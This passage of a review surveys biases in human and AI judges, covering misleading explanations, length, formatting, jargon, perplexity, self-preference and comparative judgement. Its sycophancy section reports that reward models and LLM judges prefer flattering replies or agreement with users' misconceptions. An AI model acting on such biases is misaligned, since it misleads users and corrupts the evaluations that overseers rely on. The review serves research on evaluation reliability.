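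An explanation can be real evidence for an answer, which makes it harder to treat as a misleading cue. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore kept each answer the same and varied the explanation. Fourteen multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, judged whether a single proposed answer to a question about a picture was correct. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations.

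Explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7% when there was a plain justification, and 29.9% when the explanation was deliberately persuasive. They rejected 23.3% of the right answers without an explanation and 12.6% with either kind.

Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong. If W is the rejection rate for wrong answers and R the rejection rate for right ones, then

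discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(R)

criterion: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong answers better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the average rates, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 when a plain justification is added, and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84.

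Cai and colleagues calculated c and d′ for each judge and found the same pattern, with a clear fall in c and no significant change in average d′. Overall accuracy was a poor indicator of the problem because it fell by less than two percentage points. The judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, which almost made up for the errors.

The effect depended on the explanation supporting the particular answer. Extra text alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since an explanation with no specific content made judges slightly less accepting, and one borrowed from another question made them much less accepting. More rhetorical explanations were no more effective than plainer ones.

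Twelve of the 14 judges rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more, although Luna behaved like the others on a second dataset. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied widely. It raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points in one model and lowered it by 1.0 point in another.

Evaluability predicts that explanations should matter less when judges can check the answer themselves, and a separate set of easy questions gives some support for this. The judges answered 93% of them correctly on their own, and persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%, a smaller drop than in the main test. The comparison is loose because the questions and wrong answers differed from those in the main test. There was no matching test on people, but Steyvers and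 colleagues' participants made a similar error when longer explanations raised their confidence without being any more accurate.

### A favoured turn of phrase

A cue can be as small as the order of two clauses. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. The phrase is useful when someone might believe X. The researchers classified 307 uses by commercial models and found that 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, usually because nothing had suggested X or the answer had already ruled it out.

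Peng and colleagues compared answers containing the phrase with versions reordered as "Y, not X", which keeps the content. When the phrase was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred the original in 68% to 77% of decided comparisons. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version.

They also tested two recent LLM judges on cases where nothing in the context had suggested X. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the original 0.56 against the reordered version and 0.63 against one that left out X. GPT-6.1-sol scored it 0.52 in both comparisons, close to a tie.

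Neither judge favoured the phrase more when the context called for it. This looks like a heuristic, because the judges gave credit to a form that often marks a useful correction even when there was nothing to correct. In one case, the judge called such a sentence slightly odd logically but said it preferred it because it read smoothly. That seems to be an effect of fluency, although the label experiments show that a judge's stated reasons may reveal little about why it chose an answer. Peng and colleagues did not test how readers react to the phrase.

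### People and models on the same answers

Few studies have looked for biases in human ratings as well as in model ratings. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues among the exceptions. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and models directly, using 100 pairs of answers for each of five cues: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged answers made in the same way.

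People chose the longer, padded version in 33.7% of the pairs on which they reached a majority, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. Both people and the reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time. The people in this study preferred formatting much more strongly than Soumik's two annotators did. But the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, so it is unclear how the plainer versions were made.

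The reward models were close to neutral about jargon, choosing it in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs, and they would have disagreed on about 49% (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209) if their choices had been unrelated. The reward models' choices therefore did not help predict people's.

This dislike of jargon is consistent with a preference for fluent text, but it conflicts with Hosking and colleagues' finding that annotators rated complex answers slightly higher than ordinary ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants saw the same content in simple and technical words, so they may have easily noticed that the technical words added nothing. In Hosking and colleagues' study, models wrote the complex answers from scratch, so those answers could also have differed in substance.

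The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also chose the more flattering answer much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs compared with about half for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Both kinds of model favoured vague answers more than people did, although the people in that test were the researchers, who knew what they were studying.

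The human participants had some advantages. They saw both answers and had to justify their choice in detail, which may have discouraged them from relying on cues that are hard to defend. A reward model scores each answer alone, so it cannot use a shorter answer to recognize padding in a longer one. The LLM judges were given both answers, but were prompted to justify their verdict only after giving it.

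### Why the results on length conflict

Maia Polo and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about length. They compared six LLM judges with people on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and about 2,800 rated answers from another benchmark, BigGen Bench. Their statistical model treats a judge's underlying score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

where the feature might be length or the amount of bold text. A positive γ means the judge gives the feature more credit than people do, and a negative γ means it gives less.

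All six judges gave less credit than people for length on both datasets, as shown by a negative γ. On Chatbot Arena, γ for length ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also gave less credit than people for creative, engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. The differences on technical questions were not statistically significant, though that sample was smaller.

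These results are compatible with Bharadwaj and colleagues' if people are better than models at telling useful detail from padding. Long answers on Chatbot Arena often contain more information, while the padding in the experiment is meant to add none, so people would reward length more than models do on Arena and less in the experiment. The gap may also reflect differences between the groups of people judging, since Arena users can vote on a quick impression. However, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often chose a longer but weaker document, which is a reason to doubt that people generally avoid being misled by length.

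A judge with a negative γ could still favour long answers, but less than voters do. Maia Polo and colleagues observed existing answers without changing their length, so other features of long answers could also be responsible for the difference.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 human choices between chatbot replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. Truthfulness also helped, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

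They then tested 266 misconceptions that a user might state in a chat. Some replies corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and others agreed with it convincingly. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false reply 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the model preferred the false reply 95% of the time across all misconceptions. This resembles the way plausible explanations misled the multimodal judges.

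Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is rare evidence that people and a model err in the same direction and under the same conditions. Evaluability predicts this, because the truth is harder to recognise in difficult cases. But Claude 2 estimated the difficulty levels, which may have made the pattern clearer for the reward model than it would otherwise have been.

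The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. When they chose a false reply, they were probably persuaded by its argument, since the reply did not flatter them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of plausibility than about a preference for agreement.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer the more agreeable of two replies, using three sets of human choices. Excluding pairs where both replies were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

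Some of this preference for agreement is justified, because users are often right. But results differed between the datasets when the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' grading model judged invalid. Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment participants chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often. Both groups were choosing between chatbot replies, so the preference for agreement may depend on who is judging and what they think their task is.

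### The results cue by cue

The table compares the direction and size of each effect. "Not compared" means that the evidence covers only people or only models.

| Cue | People | Models | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Chose it in 34% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Reward models chose it in 60%; LLM judges ranged from +0.44 to −0.12 (Soumik) | Opposite in reward models; mixed in LLM judges |
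| Length of real answers | Arena voters rewarded it | Six LLM judges gave it less credit (Maia Polo and colleagues) | Weaker |
| Headings and lists | 57% in one study, 89.5% in another | 73% to 97% for four LLM judges; 89.5% for reward models | Similar in reward models; stronger in most LLM judges |
| Bold text | Less credit than from LLM judges | More credit than from people | Stronger |
| Jargon | Chose it in 21% of pairs | Reward models chose it in 48% | Much weaker dislike |
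| Vagueness | Favoured less often than by models | Reward models chose it in about 61% | Stronger |
| Flattery | About 50% | LLM judges 75% to 85%; reward models slightly below people | Stronger in LLM judges; slightly weaker in reward models |
| Convincing support for a misconception | Errors rose with difficulty | Errors rose with difficulty in one reward model (Sharma and colleagues) | Shared |
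| Explanation for an answer | Longer ones raised confidence | 12 of 14 judges rejected fewer wrong answers (Cai and colleagues) | Similar, in separate experiments |
| Confident tone | Annotators reported fewer errors | Not tested | Not compared |
| Expert or date label | Not tested | Favoured experts and recent dates (Marioriyad and colleagues) | Not compared |
| Majority opinion | Not tested | GPT-3.5 often followed it (Sumita and colleagues) | Not compared |
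| "Not X, but Y" | Not tested | Favoured by most reward models and by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Peng and colleagues) | Not compared |

Several effects run in the same direction in people and models, but they are rarely the same size. The direction differs most clearly for padding and jargon, which people rejected in controlled pairs and reward models did not. Whether a model resembles people also depends on the kind of model, as in the case of flattery.

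### Whether models learn the cues from people

Developers train models on human preferences, so models might copy people's biases. The bias towards structured formatting fits this explanation well. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data for their reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. Both the reward models and the people in the experiment favoured structured answers.

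But a model can also learn a bias that people don't have. Suppose annotators ignore length and always choose the more complete answer, which is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that can measure length but cannot judge completeness will learn to score the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into a 70% chance of winning. When two answers are equally complete, the annotators have no preference, but the model still gives the longer one a 70% chance of winning.

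In the 2,500 training pairs, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, yet people strongly disliked jargon in the experiment, where the content was meant to be the same. The answers with jargon in the training data may have won because they were more expert, and the reward models may have learned to partly reward the vocabulary itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of a similar problem with agreement. If users in a dataset are often right, annotators can reward agreement for good reasons and still train a model to favor agreement itself.

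Training data can weaken these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the answer with an added cue was marked as worse. The preference for padding fell by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 30) and the preference for jargon by 26. This does not show that human choices created the preferences.

Model families differ in their biases, which is evidence against a single bias that every model copies from people. Llama 3.3 favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured them, and one of Peng and colleagues' five reward models disfavoured the phrase that most of the others favoured. The models could still have learned these biases from people, because companies may use different annotators, and the results for Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment show how much annotators can differ.

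Maia Polo and colleagues found instead that their six judges had similar biases, and suggest that the judges got them from similar training. But these biases were differences from human ratings, in the same direction for every judge. If the judges had only copied people like the Arena voters, they would not share these differences. They could have copied annotators with different tastes, or learned from text and ratings that other models produced.

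Instructions to a model judge may also lead to inappropriate agreement, even without human annotators who prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then used the resulting scores to train a small language model. Criteria that emphasised these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with criteria that played them down.

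Models could have picked up the phrase "not X, but Y" at several stages of training. Peng and colleagues found it more often in the preferred answers of two public preference datasets, but they do not establish that people made those choices. The phrase also became more common in all five open model families they examined after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before any training on preferences. They propose retraining models from the same starting point while changing only the preference pairs that contain the phrase. To test whether models inherit a preference for a cue from people, researchers could train identical models on the choices of two groups of annotators, only one of which favours the cue.

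## Is low perplexity a model's version of fluency?

If language models have anything like processing fluency, the best candidate is how predictable they find a text, which perplexity measures. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on what came before. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ])

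where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. If a rare word with a probability of 0.001 replaced the last token, the perplexity would rise to 20. Because the formula averages over tokens, a long answer doesn't automatically have a higher perplexity than a short one. The same answer can have different perplexities for different models.

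### What the parallel requires

People tend to believe text that is easy to read, and a model might similarly give higher grades to text it predicts well, which is text with low perplexity. For the parallel to hold, the model must grade predictable text higher than less predictable text of the same quality. A correlation between perplexity and grades is not enough, because clear, grammatical and correct answers are often predictable. The judge's own perplexity should also matter more than another model's, just as ease of reading depends on the reader.

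The parallel between low perplexity and fluency leaves out the feeling of ease, which people may take as a sign of truth. Nothing in the perplexity formula corresponds to a feeling, and a standard language model does as much computation for a predictable token as for a surprising one. At most, perplexity could affect a model's judgments as ease affects people's.

### Do model judges favour predictable answers?

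In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) compared model judges with people on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They calculated each model judge's perplexity for both answers, A and B, and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the model judge chose answer A with how often the human voters did.

Wataoka and colleagues first tested six models. All except two weak ones, Dolly and StableLM, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The pattern in these four models was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. The researchers then tested several Llama models, which had written none of the answers, and these also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

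Using people's votes on the same pairs helps control for quality only as far as the votes reflect it. The study did not alter answers to change their perplexity. As Wataoka and colleagues point out, predictable answers may have been on subjects the judge knew better.

A similar pattern appears when judges score one text at a time. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 and human experts rated news summaries from SummEval. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries at each coherence rating, and of the articles they summarised.

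| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, rated by GPT-4 | Articles, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated highly were much more predictable than those it rated poorly, while the experts' ratings were only weakly related to perplexity. Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias. They measured perplexity with a GPT-3 model, so the figures only approximate the summaries' perplexity under GPT-4.

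GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, but the experts did not. The format may explain part of this difference, because SummEval's annotators saw several summaries of an article together, while GPT-4 scored each summary separately. GPT-4 may have given lower scores to summaries of unusual articles without responding to their wording.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own text more highly than its quality deserves. A bias towards predictable text could cause it, because a model's own text is usually predictable to it. All six models in Wataoka and colleagues' first test had lower average perplexity for their own answers than for other models' answers.

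GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in that study. It agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. However, GPT-4's perplexities were unavailable, so the perplexity test did not include it. Another model, OASST-Pythia, assigned low perplexity to its own text and favoured low-perplexity answers, yet it did not favour its own, contrary to what perplexity alone would suggest.

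Measuring self-preference is difficult because a judge's own answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, addressed this with human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models. In simplified form, their statistical model is

judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

In one illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to an unrelated model's. When fitted to the real ratings, the formula showed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, particularly for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, but gaps between leading models can be just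 as small. Allowing for length hardly changed the results.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so their results do not show why self-preference occurs. Their method also assumes that people and model judges share any other biases. If a model judge rates a certain style higher than people do, and often writes in that style, the formula counts the difference as self-preference.

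A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model often answers badly on questions it finds hard, and it may be an unreliable judge of anyone's answers to those questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and found that judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. After correcting for this uncertainty, half of the experiments' results were no longer statistically significant, although some evidence of bias remained.

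### How much of self-preference does perplexity explain?

The best estimate comes from a study of related models, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Four model families judged pairs of answers from those same families, in both orders, and no judge saw its own text. The Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, a bias of 7.6 percentage points. Yi had the same bias, and the average across the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing the support that each judge gave to different families instead made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse.

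Text from a judge's own model family was much more predictable to that judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for related models and −1.38 for unrelated ones (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. Adding human judgments of quality, which were available for some of the pairs, did not reduce the effect.

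Awuni and colleagues caution that the 61% is not the share of the bias that predictability causes. Models in the same family may share standards for a good answer, which would lead them both to predict each other's answers well and to rate them highly. The researchers measured predictability over only the first 400 characters, so the figure also may not hold for whole answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared outputs with similar perplexity and measured how often judges wrongly decided that an output met a specific criterion. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, judges were 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own programs as those of unrelated models (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for a test of following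 instructions, where the interval included 1. Most of the self-preference left after this matching was therefore in code. The matching was loose, because a quarter of the outputs covers a range of perplexities.

Shared mistakes may explain some of the bias in code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with about 2% for programs by unrelated models. Strong models' errors are hard to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when grading, regardless of how predictable the code is to it.

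*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides evidence that models prefer model-written text in general. It reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If each judge relied on its own perplexity, it should have favoured its own descriptions most. But judges' extra preference for their own text averaged only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6).

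Text that one model finds predictable may be predictable to others too, so a general bias towards predictable text could explain the shared preference. The analysis did not include perplexity, so a common liking for polished sales writing could also explain it. Awuni and colleagues may have found a clearer family effect because their judges compared two model-written answers, where small differences in familiarity can matter more.

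Knowing who wrote an answer can also change its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that scores for the same text shifted when it was labelled as the judge's own or another model's. Familiarity with the wording cannot explain that shift, because only the label changed. Judges may also recognise their own work without a label. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the ratio for code was 1.88 when the judge said it had written the program and 0.72 when it said it had not. But recognition is not clearly a separate explanation from perplexity, because a judge might recognise its own text partly by how predictable it is.

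### Feedback from teaching assistants and a model

Some researchers treat self-preference as evidence of familiarity bias without measuring perplexity. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, collected feedback on programming students' answers, with 270 pieces written by nine teaching assistants and 90 by OpenAI's o1. Three researchers who did not know the source of the feedback rated o1's 8.5 out of 10 on average and the assistants' about 7.9. When o1 graded the same feedback, it rated its own higher than the researchers had and the assistants' lower.

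Chen and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, but o1 may also have interpreted the criteria differently from the researchers. It had received similar guidelines when writing the feedback, so it could have followed its own interpretation and then given the result high scores for matching it. The researchers had also discussed their disagreements in three rounds of practice grading, and o1 had not taken part. o1 also disagreed with them about feedback written only by humans. They rated one assistant 9.6 and another 7.0, while o1 rated the two about equally.

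### Why judges prefer English

Another test is to compare languages, because text in widely used languages is usually easier for models to predict. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. One answer was in English and the other was in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured the English answer and others favoured the answer in the question's language.

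Zhou and colleagues then examined whether perplexity explained these preferences. For M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, the correlation between the difference in log perplexity and its preference was about −0.3 to −0.4 in comparisons of English and Chinese answers. Perplexity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences (the square of the correlation). The other 84% to 91% includes noise and everything else that affected the verdicts, so not all of it is language bias.

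Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of language by comparing a statistical model based only on perplexity with one that also included the answers' languages. Adding language improved the predictions, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and less for Chinese. Judges could still favour English at the same difference in perplexity.

The size of this remaining effect is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's usual style before measuring perplexity, which may have added errors. Errors in measuring perplexity can make language appear to explain more than it does. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because models split words into more tokens in some languages than in others.

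Poor understanding may explain the Yoruba results better than fluency does, because some judges were close to chance even when both answers were in the same language. In terms of evaluability, a judge that understands only the English answer has little basis for judging the other one, and may choose the one it understands.

### Three tests from the psychology of fluency

Psychologists have found that the effect of ease on people can depend on context, change with training and weaken after a specific warning. None of the studies above fully tests whether the effect of perplexity on models does the same.

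Ease of processing often affects people more when it differs from what they expected. Perplexity depends on context, because earlier words affect the probability of later ones, but it doesn't measure whether a text was more predictable than the model's probabilities implied. Suppose a model gives four possible tokens a probability of 25% each. Whichever appears, the perplexity for that token is 4, as expected. If the model instead gives one token 75% and another 25%, and the less likely one appears, the perplexity is again 4, but the model's probabilities imply an expected value of about 1.8.

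None of the perplexity studies compares actual with expected predictability in this way. They also don't test whether a predictable answer benefits more when a judge sees it among unpredictable answers than among equally predictable ones. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable articles, which involves context but does not test relative fluency. A contrast effect should do the opposite and make a predictable summary look better after a difficult article.

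People can learn to treat easy-to-read statements as false. An equivalent experiment would train a model judge on pairs in which the less predictable answer is always better, then test whether it prefers unpredictable answers on new topics. The nearest evidence concerns other preferences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the data used in a judge's later training affects its self-preference, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used further training to reduce reward models' preference for padding and jargon. Neither result shows that a model can learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of a worse answer. Training also changes which texts are predictable to a model, so researchers would need to remeasure perplexity afterwards.

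Zhou and colleagues told their judges not to consider the language of the answers, but most still favoured English in some conditions. They did not run the same comparisons without this instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the bias without removing it. Warning judges about predictable wording would be a more direct test.

Another remedy is to ask the judge to think for longer, but the evidence for it is weak. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more reasoning effort, although the estimates were imprecise. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps.

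### How far the analogy holds

Low perplexity affects model judges in the same direction as fluency affects people. Several model judges favour predictable text more than people do, even when the models did not write it. But there is little evidence that this effect depends on the same conditions as fluency does in people, and no evidence that it involves the same process. Perplexity can therefore help predict some model errors, but the evidence does not show that it is a model's version of fluency.

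The main missing evidence is an experiment that changes an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same, which Awuni and colleagues also recommend. A simple way to do this would be to include the answer earlier in the prompt as part of an unrelated task, then ask the judge to grade it. The wording would be identical, but the answer would be more predictable to the judge the second time. This would closely match the experiments in which people give more credence to statements they have already read.

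Another experiment could use two judges and two equally good versions of an answer, chosen so that each judge finds a different version more predictable. If each judge prefers the version it predicts better, its own perplexity probably influences its preference. If both prefer the same version, the cause is more likely a feature of the text that both models favor.

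## Ratings against comparisons in human judges

An experiment on hiring provides the clearest evidence that people rely less on an irrelevant cue when they compare options. The evidence on graded answers is weaker. Examiners who compare exam scripts still respond to features that should not count, and few studies have had people both score and compare the same answers.

### Hiring from one candidate or two

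Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested whether employers rely less on gender stereotypes when they see two candidates. Students first did two rounds of a paid task. Some added up sets of two-digit numbers, which fits a stereotype about men, while others searched for words in a grid of letters, which fits a stereotype about women.

Other students then acted as employers. They saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, and knew that the average score was 10. They could hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and earned $1 for each correct answer their employee gave in the second round. In separate evaluation, each employer saw one man or woman who had scored 9 or 10. In joint evaluation, each employer saw a man and a woman, one who had scored 9 and one who had scored 10, and could hire either of them or take a random employee.

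Gender did not help predict performance. Men and women did about equally well in both tasks, and first-round scores predicted second-round scores equally well for both. To earn as much as possible, employers should have ignored gender and avoided anyone who had scored 9. The table shows what they did, according to the study's manuscript.

| Share of employers who hired | Saw one candidate | Saw two candidates |
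|---|---|---|
| The candidate whose gender fitted the stereotype, both tasks | 66% | 32% |
| The candidate with a score of 9, both tasks | 51% | 8% |
| The man with a score of 9, adding task | 65% | 3% |
| The woman with a score of 10, adding task | 44% | 57% |

In the adding task, employers who saw one candidate were more willing to hire a weaker man than a stronger woman. Those who saw both strongly preferred the stronger woman.

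An employer who chose at random would hire a given candidate 50% of the time in separate evaluation and 33% in joint evaluation, which explains part of the drop from one column to the next. Comparing the genders within each format is therefore safer. In separate evaluation, fitting the stereotype raised a candidate's chance of being hired by 16.5 percentage points. In joint evaluation, employers hired the candidate who fitted the stereotype 32% of the time and the other candidate 31%.

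Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study concludes that the gender gap disappeared in joint evaluation, and recommends that organisations evaluate candidates in groups. But whether the format changed the effect of gender is less certain. The difference in that effect between formats was significant only at the 10% level, and was no longer significant once the analysis also let the effect of the score vary by format.

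The format had a much clearer influence on the effect of the score. Scoring 10 instead of 9 raised a candidate's chance of being hired by 9.9 percentage points in separate evaluation, which was not significant, and by 46.2 points in joint evaluation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that comparison increases the weight given to quality than that it reduces the weight given to a misleading cue.

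### Why the employers changed their minds

Evaluability explains only part of this result. Employers in both formats knew the average score, so even those who saw one candidate could tell that 9 was below average. They may have thought a one-point shortfall too small to matter until they saw a candidate without it.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Comparison may prompt people to reason more carefully instead of following their intuition. It also gives them more information, since a woman who outscores a man at arithmetic is evidence against the stereotype.

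A smaller experiment tested whether employers simply disliked hiring people for work that didn't fit the stereotype. Employers saw one candidate's second-round score, which would determine the employers' pay. Gender made little difference even without a second candidate for comparison. Employers hired candidates who fitted the stereotype 46% of the time and the others 43% of the time. This suggests that employers in the main experiment had used gender to predict performance, much as a grader might use length to predict quality.

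The main experiment never paired a man and a woman with equal scores, so it doesn't show whether gender would have decided a tie. Gender could still have mattered in joint evaluation, because the candidate who scored 10 was only about as good as a random employee. The employers had an easier task than most graders, because they could read each candidate's score.

Comparison can also fail to direct attention to the right attribute. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, studied the tendency to judge people by the results of their actions rather than their intentions. Participants evaluated someone whose fair intentions led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both people together. The researchers expected that seeing both would reduce the bias, but it did not. One possible reason is that comparison makes differences in outcomes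 as easy to notice as differences in intentions.

This paper calls for some caution because Francesca Gino co-wrote it, and people have questioned the data in some of her other work. The paper appears on Many Co-Authors, a site where her colleagues report who collected the data for their joint studies.

### Comparative judgement in schools

In comparative judgement, examiners choose the better of two exam scripts or rank a small pack of them. They judge each script as a whole, without adding up marks for individual questions. A statistical model such as Bradley–Terry then turns their judgements into a score for each script.

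*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) tested whether irrelevant features affect comparative judgments. The scripts came from a physical education exam for 16-year-olds, marked out of 60, that gave no credit for spelling or presentation. Volunteers copied out 40 scripts by hand, ten for each of four features. For three of the features, the same volunteer made both a faithful copy and an altered copy of each script. For the fourth, handwriting, the researchers compared each hard-to-read original with a volunteer's clearer copy.

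Ten experienced examiners each ranked 20 packs of four scripts, and no examiner saw both versions of the same script. The table shows the changes in the scripts' scores as approximate exam marks, with confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Change to the script | Average effect, in marks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings-out, arrows and insertions tidied up | +0.95 | −6.4 to 8.3 |
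| Clearer handwriting | +4.65 | −0.1 to 9.4 |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar corrected | +1.25 | −2.3 to 4.8 |
| Some wrong answers replaced with blanks | −5.20 | −9.6 to −0.8 |

Blanks had the clearest effect. A wrong answer and a blank both earn zero under the mark scheme, yet examiners ranked scripts lower when they had more blanks. Chambers and Cunningham suggest that examiners may use blanks as a quick way to tell scripts apart, or may give some credit for trying. In an earlier experiment on chemistry scripts, published in 2009, Tom Bramley found that blanks lowered a script's judged quality by about two marks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

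The effect of handwriting was borderline significant (p = 0.054). Part of it may be legitimate, since examiners can't credit an answer they can't read. But some examiners also reacted to how the writing looked. One said, "The writing is lovely, which does help a marker." Others said they tried to ignore the handwriting.

Chambers and Cunningham conclude that untidiness and spelling did not appear to affect the judgments. Their evidence on untidiness is weak, because the confidence interval includes effects larger than the one they found for handwriting. The evidence on spelling is better, since its interval is narrower and Bramley also found that the quality of written English had little influence.

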